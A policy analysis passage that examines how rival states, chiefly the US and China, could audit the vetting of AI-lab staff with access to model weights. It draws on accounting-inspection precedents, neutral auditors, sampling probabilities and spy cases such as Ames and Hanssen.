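The American and Chinese accounts of the 2022 inspections differ on how China handled personal data. The board reported that the Chinese side had not withheld or redacted anything. But China's securities regulator said it had given "proper treatment" to some data in the papers, including personally identifiable information (*China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question*, reproduced by Mondo Visione, 2022). It also said that the Americans had received the papers through the Chinese regulator and held the interviews with Chinese participation.

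The likely explanation is a "view only" procedure, which the Congressional Research Service mentions in its summary of the American position. Inspectors can read sensitive papers in full but cannot keep copies. An inspector in Hong Kong might have read a complete payroll list with names and identity numbers, then taken home a version with those details removed. The SEC has not published the protocol, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders cannot check whether it worked this way. The PCAOB's general practice is similar. According to its notice on personal data, it sometimes only reviews information in a firm's papers and sometimes keeps a copy to support a finding.

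An inspector at an AI lab could use the same procedure, reading a custodian's file in a closed room and leaving with only a note that the lab had done the interview in March, found debts and recorded a reason for accepting them. Beijing would then have no copies of the files for someone else to steal, though the inspector could still remember the most damaging details.

View-only access works better for accounts than for vetting, because the personal data in financial audit papers are mostly incidental. An inspector checking whether a company's sales are real seldom needs to keep the customers' identity numbers. In a vetting file, personal details such as debts, relatives and old arrests are the evidence. If the inspector concluded that the lab had wrongly trusted someone who had gambling debts, and the lab disagreed, the inspector's government could hardly pursue the complaint without discussing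 the debts.

Chinese officials' participation in the interviews would be a bigger problem at a lab. An accountant can explain an invoice with an official in the room, but an engineer would be much less likely to admit in front of that official that the lab had skipped some background checks because the government told it to.

### Access to Chinese firms since 2022

China has kept the audits open to inspection for four years, although some American officials doubt that the access is complete. Williams (2023) said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that inspectors again had complete access in 2023. By then they had inspected firms whose clients made up 99 per cent of the market value of US-listed companies with mainland Chinese or Hong Kong auditors.

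The board also fined a mainland firm, Shandong Haoxin, and several of its staff. Williams said the case would have been impossible without witnesses and documents from China. PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong were fined a combined $7 million for failing to detect or prevent widespread cheating on internal training tests, in which more than 1,000 people shared answers. The firms' records would have shown that these people had passed, so an audit of vetting that only counts completed forms could miss similar cheating.

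A trading ban remains a threat, and at the end of 2022 Congress shortened the period of obstruction that triggers it from three years to two. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that new members of the accounting board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

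China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland, and the American side insisted that it would not lower its inspection standards there. The inspectors had worked only in Hong Kong in 2022, so the fieldwork in Shanghai suggests that access has become more routine. Outsiders still can't tell from this whether the suspicions that Atkins mentioned are justified.

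### How far each regime goes

The regimes differ most in whether the inspectors can read individual files and whether anyone suffers when they find a failure:

| Regime | Who inspects | Access to individual files | Who learns the result | After a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO security audits | Auditors certified by ICAO | Not mentioned in its principles | The audited state, with two charts for other members | About a month to fix it, then a warning to all members without details |
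| European Commission airport inspections | Commission inspectors | Documents needed to assess compliance, probably including proof of checks | The inspected state, then the authorities of the other member states | An alert to other member states, which consider extra security for flights |
| IPPAS missions | Invited experts from several countries | Only what the host chooses to show | The host state | Advice, and perhaps a follow-up mission |
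| US help to Russia and Pakistan | Nobody, beyond limited checks on equipment | No public sign of any | The host state | The United States could reduce its help |
| US inspections of Chinese audits | American inspectors, with Chinese officials involved | Complete papers for a sample of audits, some probably view-only | The US board, with a partial public report | Fines for firms, and a trading ban if China obstructs inspections |

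Inspectors get the most access where one side can withhold something valuable from the other. Egypt wanted Russian tourists, and China wanted its companies to keep their American investors. The American arms-export rule 22 CFR 126.18, which gives Washington access to foreign companies' screening records, depends on similar leverage. Where inspections depend mainly on a shared interest, as with ICAO and IPPAS, states have shown inspectors their rules and procedures but withheld most of the details. Even NATO's inspectors, who work among allies, do not get members' investigation files.

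None of the inspections in the table clearly gives a foreign state a named person's complete vetting file. The accounting board has read complete audit files, but those are mainly about companies. The precedents therefore show that a state can let a rival see confidential records, but they also support the view that states do not show rivals private details about staff in their most sensitive jobs.

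### Why rival AI labs are a harder case

Neither the United States nor China can threaten the other's AI labs with anything as simple as the trading ban. Each could instead offer something the other wants. For example, the United States could offer to sell China more advanced AI chips, and China could offer secure supplies of rare earths. But both governments already use these as leverage in other disputes, and might not want to use them to get access to personnel records.

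The two states could instead make their inspections reciprocal. If China turned American inspectors away from the lab in Hangzhou, the United States would turn Chinese inspectors away from the lab in California. This would deter cheating only if both governments valued what they learned from the inspections more than the secrecy they gave up. Otherwise, a government might be happy for the inspections to end.

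Enforcement would also be weaker than within one country. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and identified capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement as the four elements of an effective regime. Under the strictest of its models for AI, the US government could inspect a lab in person and suspend its operations if it failed. China could do neither to an American lab. It could only complain, withdraw from the agreement or retaliate.

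The deeper difference is that the auditing state is one of the main threats that the vetting is meant to guard against. When ICAO checks an airport, nobody expects another member state to use the findings to put a bomb on a plane. The American accounting board gains little from knowing which Chinese accountant has a sick parent. China's intelligence services would gain much more from knowing this about an American custodian, as would the United States about a custodian in Hangzhou. The nearest parallels are the UN inspectors' demand for the names of Iraq's weapons staff and Iran's suspicion that inspectors had exposed its scientists.

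A theft of weights would also be much harder to remedy than most of the failures these regimes deal with. When the accounting board finds faults in a firm's quality controls, the firm has a year to correct them before the board makes them public. ICAO can give a state a month to correct a fault. If a lab with 60 custodians has failed to vet one of them, that person might copy the weights within the month, and nobody could get the copy back.

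Inspections that sample a few files suit accounting better than vetting for the same reason. Eight audits out of about 200 companies were enough to show that two large firms often did poor work. But if one custodian were disloyal, an inspector who read eight of the lab's 60 vetting files at random would have only about a 13 per cent chance of opening that custodian's file, and might see nothing wrong in it.

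The accounting dispute took nearly 20 years to resolve, even with $1.3 trillion of shares at stake in its last phase. Frontier models become outdated in a small fraction of that time. The United States and China would probably have to start with something both have accepted before, such as an invited mission to review the vetting rules at a site the host chooses, and negotiate over the records during the mission.

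## How a neutral auditor could check AI lab vetting, and what a pass would show

A neutral auditor accepted by both states could read the vetting files and tell the auditing state only what the two governments had agreed to disclose. China would learn whether the American lab had vetted its 60 custodians properly, without any Chinese official seeing a file. No frontier lab is known to have had such an audit for a foreign government, but commercial auditors already do a more limited version of this work at thousands of companies.

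### Commercial audits of staff screening

Companies that sell software to banks or hospitals usually have to prove that they protect their customers' data. Many use a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under the rules of the American accountants' professional body, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. ISO 27001 calls for background checks before people join and from time to time afterwards, in proportion to the risk, but the company chooses which checks to run. For SOC 2, the company describes its own controls, including those on staff screening, and the auditor tests them.

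If a company has promised to check every new employee's criminal record before their first day, the auditor asks for a list of everyone hired during the audit period, picks perhaps 25 names, and asks for proof that each check came back in time. The proof is often just a page from the screening firm's website with a date and the word "complete". The auditor lists any late checks as exceptions. The auditor doesn't normally ask whether the company was right to hire someone, and a company that promised very little can pass easily.

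Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, so outside auditors have probably already sampled some of the labs' staff screening records. But these audits are mainly meant to reassure customers that their data is safe, and auditors don't have to check the staff who can copy the model weights as a separate group.

A lot of vetting can be checked this way. NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023), a guide from the British government's protective-security advisers, describes a British standard that many private screening firms follow. The employer has to cover at least the last three years of a candidate's life, with no unverified gap longer than 31 days. It must finish within 12 weeks of the person starting work, or 16 weeks if the checks go back more than five years. An auditor can see whether a company has kept to these rules mostly by comparing dates.

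NPSA notes that most screening checks give a true or false answer. For the others, it advises employers to agree guidelines in advance, such as what makes a credit report unacceptable. It also suggests keeping a "verification record" for each person that lists the checks and their results. These records would be the natural ones for an auditor to sample.

### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

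On September 29, 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the companies agreed to hire a new kind of outside auditor by the end of the year.

These auditors will probably not look at staff vetting. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. The controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into other systems. The White House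 statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", and neither text mentions personnel.

A company could read the accord more broadly. Whether the monitoring works depends partly on the people who can switch it off, so an auditor might reasonably ask who they are and how the company chose them. But the company would have to agree to this. The pledges also set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

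Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is assessing, and customers might mistake a pass on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would profit from such rules, but the complaint is fair, because a lab that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

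Other plans for AI security have the same weakness. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is strict in most respects, but it would let a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the lab's secure facilities. Mitch and colleagues describe an industry-run scheme with third-party audits and a public register of certified labs. They rate the security it would achieve as only medium-low, because standards might have to stay lenient to attract members. A foreign government would need an auditor that the lab could not choose or dismiss.

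### A design for a neutral audit

The two governments would start by agreeing on a checklist. For each custodian, it might require:

- proof of identity from original documents
- a work history with no unexplained gap over 31 days
- criminal and financial checks
- interviews with the custodian and two referees
- a decision signed by someone with the power to refuse access
- a review within the past 13 months

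A file that lacks any of these is deficient. If the lab found something worrying, such as large debts, the auditor would check that the decision-maker had written down a reason for accepting it. The auditor would not report whether the reason was good.

The lab would then give both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of all 60 records, so that it could not change a file later without being detected.

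The next step is choosing which files to open, which neither side should control. Each delegation could pick a secret number and seal it in the same way. Both would then reveal their numbers, and a program that both had inspected would use the sum to draw 20 of the 60 files. If either side picked its number at random, the other could not steer the draw. A delegation that refused to reveal its number would have to forfeit the round. Otherwise, it could back out whenever it disliked the likely result. The lab would learn which files it had to produce only an hour or so before the auditors read them, so it would have very little time to fabricate an interview.

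The auditors would read the files at the lab, in pairs and without phones, and would take no copies. Reading the files on site could also ease the legal problem in Dublin. If an Irish firm read the files there and sent only totals to the two governments, hardly any personal data would leave the EU. The firm would still need a legal basis for reading sensitive data about the staff.

Only the answers on a fixed form would leave the building: how many records the lab had sealed, how many the auditors had read, how many were deficient and which item was missing from each. The form should have no space for comments, because a remark about an engineer with a brother in Shenzhen could identify him. If the auditors found a deficient file, the lab would suspend that person's access the same day and restore it once the auditors had confirmed the correction. China would learn that this had happened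 but not whose file it was.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea for arms control. They developed equipment to measure plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' secret design. The detector would take detailed readings, but inspectors would see only a green or red light. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into use. Human auditors are harder to restrict than a detector because their memories can't be erased after the visit.

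### How many files to read

If three of the 60 files are deficient and the auditors read 20 at random, the chance that they miss all three is

(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) ≈ 0.29.

They therefore have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise this to 95 per cent, they would have to read 38 files. The numbers change a lot with how many files are deficient:

| Files read | 1 deficient | 3 deficient | 6 deficient |
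|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 38 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 57 | 95% | over 99% | 100% |

The most important case for model weights is when only one file is deficient. The chance of finding that file equals the share of files the auditors read, so they would need to read 57 of the 60 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Commercial auditors can use small samples because they are looking for habitual lapses. If a company with 3,000 employees skips 5 per cent of its checks, a sample of 25 has about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one skipped check. The customer mostly wants to know whether the company is careless, and can tolerate one missing check.

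Two pairs of auditors could read all 60 files in three weeks, if each file took a pair half a day. The reason to read fewer is privacy. A sensible compromise would be to check a short verification record for every custodian, with a pseudonym in place of the name, and then open 20 full files to see whether those records are accurate. The auditors would be certain to notice any check that the lab admitted it had skipped, but they would have only a one-in-three chance of catching a single false entry.

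Repeating the audit makes it more likely to catch a bad file. If the auditors draw 20 files at random from the full set each year, a single bad file has about a 30 per cent chance of not being drawn in three years. They could cover everyone in that time by never drawing the same file twice, but then the lab would know that files already drawn were safe until the three years ended.

### Missing people and invented files

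The auditors cannot find people who have no file by reading the lab's files, so they need a separate count of everyone who can reach the weights. They could get one from the storage system's list of permissions, its log of who has opened the weights, or badge records at the doors. If 63 accounts can read the weights and the lab has sealed 60 records, the auditors would ask about the other three. One might belong to an automated program, and the other two to technicians at the company that runs the data centre, whom the lab has never vetted. The auditors should also count administrators who cannot read the weights but could give themselves permission.

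To match accounts to files, the auditors need names or another identifier. The lab could give each employee a code that appears in both the access system and the vetting record, and the auditors could compare the two lists. But the lab issues the codes, so it could give two people the same one. To rule this out, the auditors would have to stand at the vault door on days they choose and check that everyone who enters has a different code.

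The auditors would then know the custodians' faces and could probably find many of them on LinkedIn. So they would carry in their memories the target list that the lab had tried to avoid creating. For the lab, that is still much better than the Chinese government having the list, provided the government cannot get it from the auditors.

Even this audit would not catch everything. The lab keeps the access logs and could delete an entry, although sealing the logs daily would reveal later changes. A host state determined to cheat could also store a second copy of the weights in a building the auditors did not know about.

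Forged files are a more ordinary problem. USIS, a private company, once carried out a large share of the US government's background investigations. In 2014, the Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had submitted at least 665,000 investigations as complete without doing the quality reviews its contract required. The company gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. An auditor who checked only whether the files were marked complete would have found nothing wrong.

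The best defence against forgery is to talk to people. The auditors could ask a custodian in private whether the March interview took place and roughly how long it lasted, and could phone the referees. This would probably expose an interview that a busy security officer had made up. If the host state was behind the forgery, it could tell everyone to lie, but for 20 files with two referees each, 20 custodians and 40 referees would have to tell consistent stories to strangers.

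### Choosing the auditors

The two governments would also have to agree on who is neutral. They tried this once before in Korea, where the 1953 armistice set up a commission of neutral nations to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Americans soon accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North and spying in the South. In 1956 they had the inspection teams removed from the South.

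China has its own reasons to distrust neutral countries. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had been reading its customers' messages. China was never a customer, but it would still be unlikely to accept a Swiss audit firm just because Switzerland is neutral.

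A more promising method is to let each government strike out candidates. From a list of 12, each could reject up to four without giving a reason, leaving at least four. The limit would stop either government from rejecting most of the candidates. States may object to the inspectors the IAEA proposes to send them, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors working there. Both governments should also pay the auditors from a joint fund, so that no auditor depends on a lab for the next contract.

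China would probably reject an auditor whom the United States had cleared if that auditor worked alone. Someone who holds an American clearance has satisfied Washington of their loyalty and could go to prison for revealing its secrets, so Beijing would suspect that Washington could dictate the findings. The lab would likewise reject an auditor whom only Beijing had vetted. The two governments could each investigate the same candidates by their own methods, or each appoint one auditor and require both to sign the form. Under the two-signature rule, China's auditor could refuse to sign a false pass, but could also refuse to sign a true one because relations between the two countries had worsened.

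Even with these checks, a neutral auditor could not see the government's classified files. So if a lab vets its staff together with the government, the auditor could confirm only that each custodian had a favourable recommendation.

The auditors would also become targets for recruitment. An auditor who has read 20 files knows more about those custodians' troubles than most of their colleagues do, and is not monitored by the lab. Russia might find one indebted auditor easier to approach than 20 engineers. The two governments could use separate teams for the American and Chinese labs, so that nobody knew the staff of both, and could vet the auditors as thoroughly as the custodians. Vetting the auditors need not require an endless chain of further audits, because the checks on auditors can be a little less perfect than the checks on custodians. An auditor cannot copy the weights, and the worst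 a disloyal one could do is sign a false report or give away a list of targets.

### What a pass would show

If the auditors read every file in their sample, matched every account to a record, and reported no deficiencies, China would have good evidence that the lab followed the agreed procedure for the people the auditors knew about. It would have much weaker evidence that none of those people was a spy, because a lab can follow a vetting procedure perfectly and still miss a spy.

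The US National Research Council worked through an example of this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a lie-detector test that is probably more accurate than real polygraph screening. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
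| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the strict setting, the agency catches most of the ten spies but also fails about 200 honest employees for each spy it catches. With the lenient setting, it passes nearly all the honest employees, but eight of the spies keep their jobs.

A pass on the lenient setting only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. A pass on the strict setting lowers it to about one in 4,200. If a lab filled its 60 custodian posts from a similar group, the chance of at least one spy among them would be about 6 per cent without the test, 5 per cent with the lenient setting and 1.4 per cent with the strict setting.

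These figures are made up and describe only one kind of test. Nobody knows how many spies ordinary vetting misses, and the share of spies among applicants to a frontier lab could be much higher than one in 1,000. But the same trade-off applies to interviews and credit checks. An auditor who confirmed that everyone had taken the test would pass the lab at either setting, so the agreement should also cover how strict the rules are. China should care about that at least as much as about whether the lab follows them.

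A lab can probably be stricter than a large agency. To fill 60 posts at the strict setting, it would turn away about 11 honest candidates, most of whom could do other work at the lab. This would be unpleasant for them, particularly if colleagues guessed why, but far less disruptive than removing 1,598 people.

A spy can have a clean vetting record, as Aldrich Ames did. He had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. The Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, so an auditor who opened his file in 1992 would have found dated records of the required tests, with favourable results. By then he had also paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

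A procedural audit might have done more good at the FBI. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. During that time the bureau never gave him a polygraph test or made him file a detailed financial disclosure. An outsider could have spotted both gaps by reading the bureau's rules, without opening Hanssen's file. Checking his bank accounts might have exposed him, though a polygraph might not have, since Ames passed his tests.

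The auditors could test the vetting by sending the lab a fake applicant with an invented employer and seeing whether anyone noticed. Governments test airports like this. According to results that leaked in 2015, undercover testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which a review of the screeners' paperwork would probably not have revealed. The lab would have to agree in advance to receive fake applicants at unannounced times. Failing the test would be very informative, but passing it would not prove that the lab could stop a real intelligence service, which can spend years on a false identity.

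A pass has value even though spies like Ames exist, because consistent vetting makes an attacker's work slower and more expensive. NPSA notes that just telling applicants about the screening can significantly deter attackers. An agent who applies anyway needs at least three years of work history with no unexplained month, and former employers who will answer the lab's calls. A frontier model is superseded several times in three years, so the intelligence service would have to start preparing long before it knew which lab was worth stealing from.

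The two-person rule makes infiltration even harder, because a service must place two custodians. If two in five of its agents get through the vetting, it needs five applicants on average, and each rejection gives the lab a chance to notice a pattern. If the lab skipped its checks, the service would need only two applicants.

Someone like Ames, who turns after years in the job, faces almost none of these difficulties. The lab depends on re-screening and monitoring to guard against such a person. These are also the easiest parts of vetting to put off when everyone is busy, so the auditors should look hardest at those records. If they draw 20 of the 60 files each year, a manager who postpones a review runs a one-in-three risk that they will open that file, which is probably enough to get most reviews done on time.
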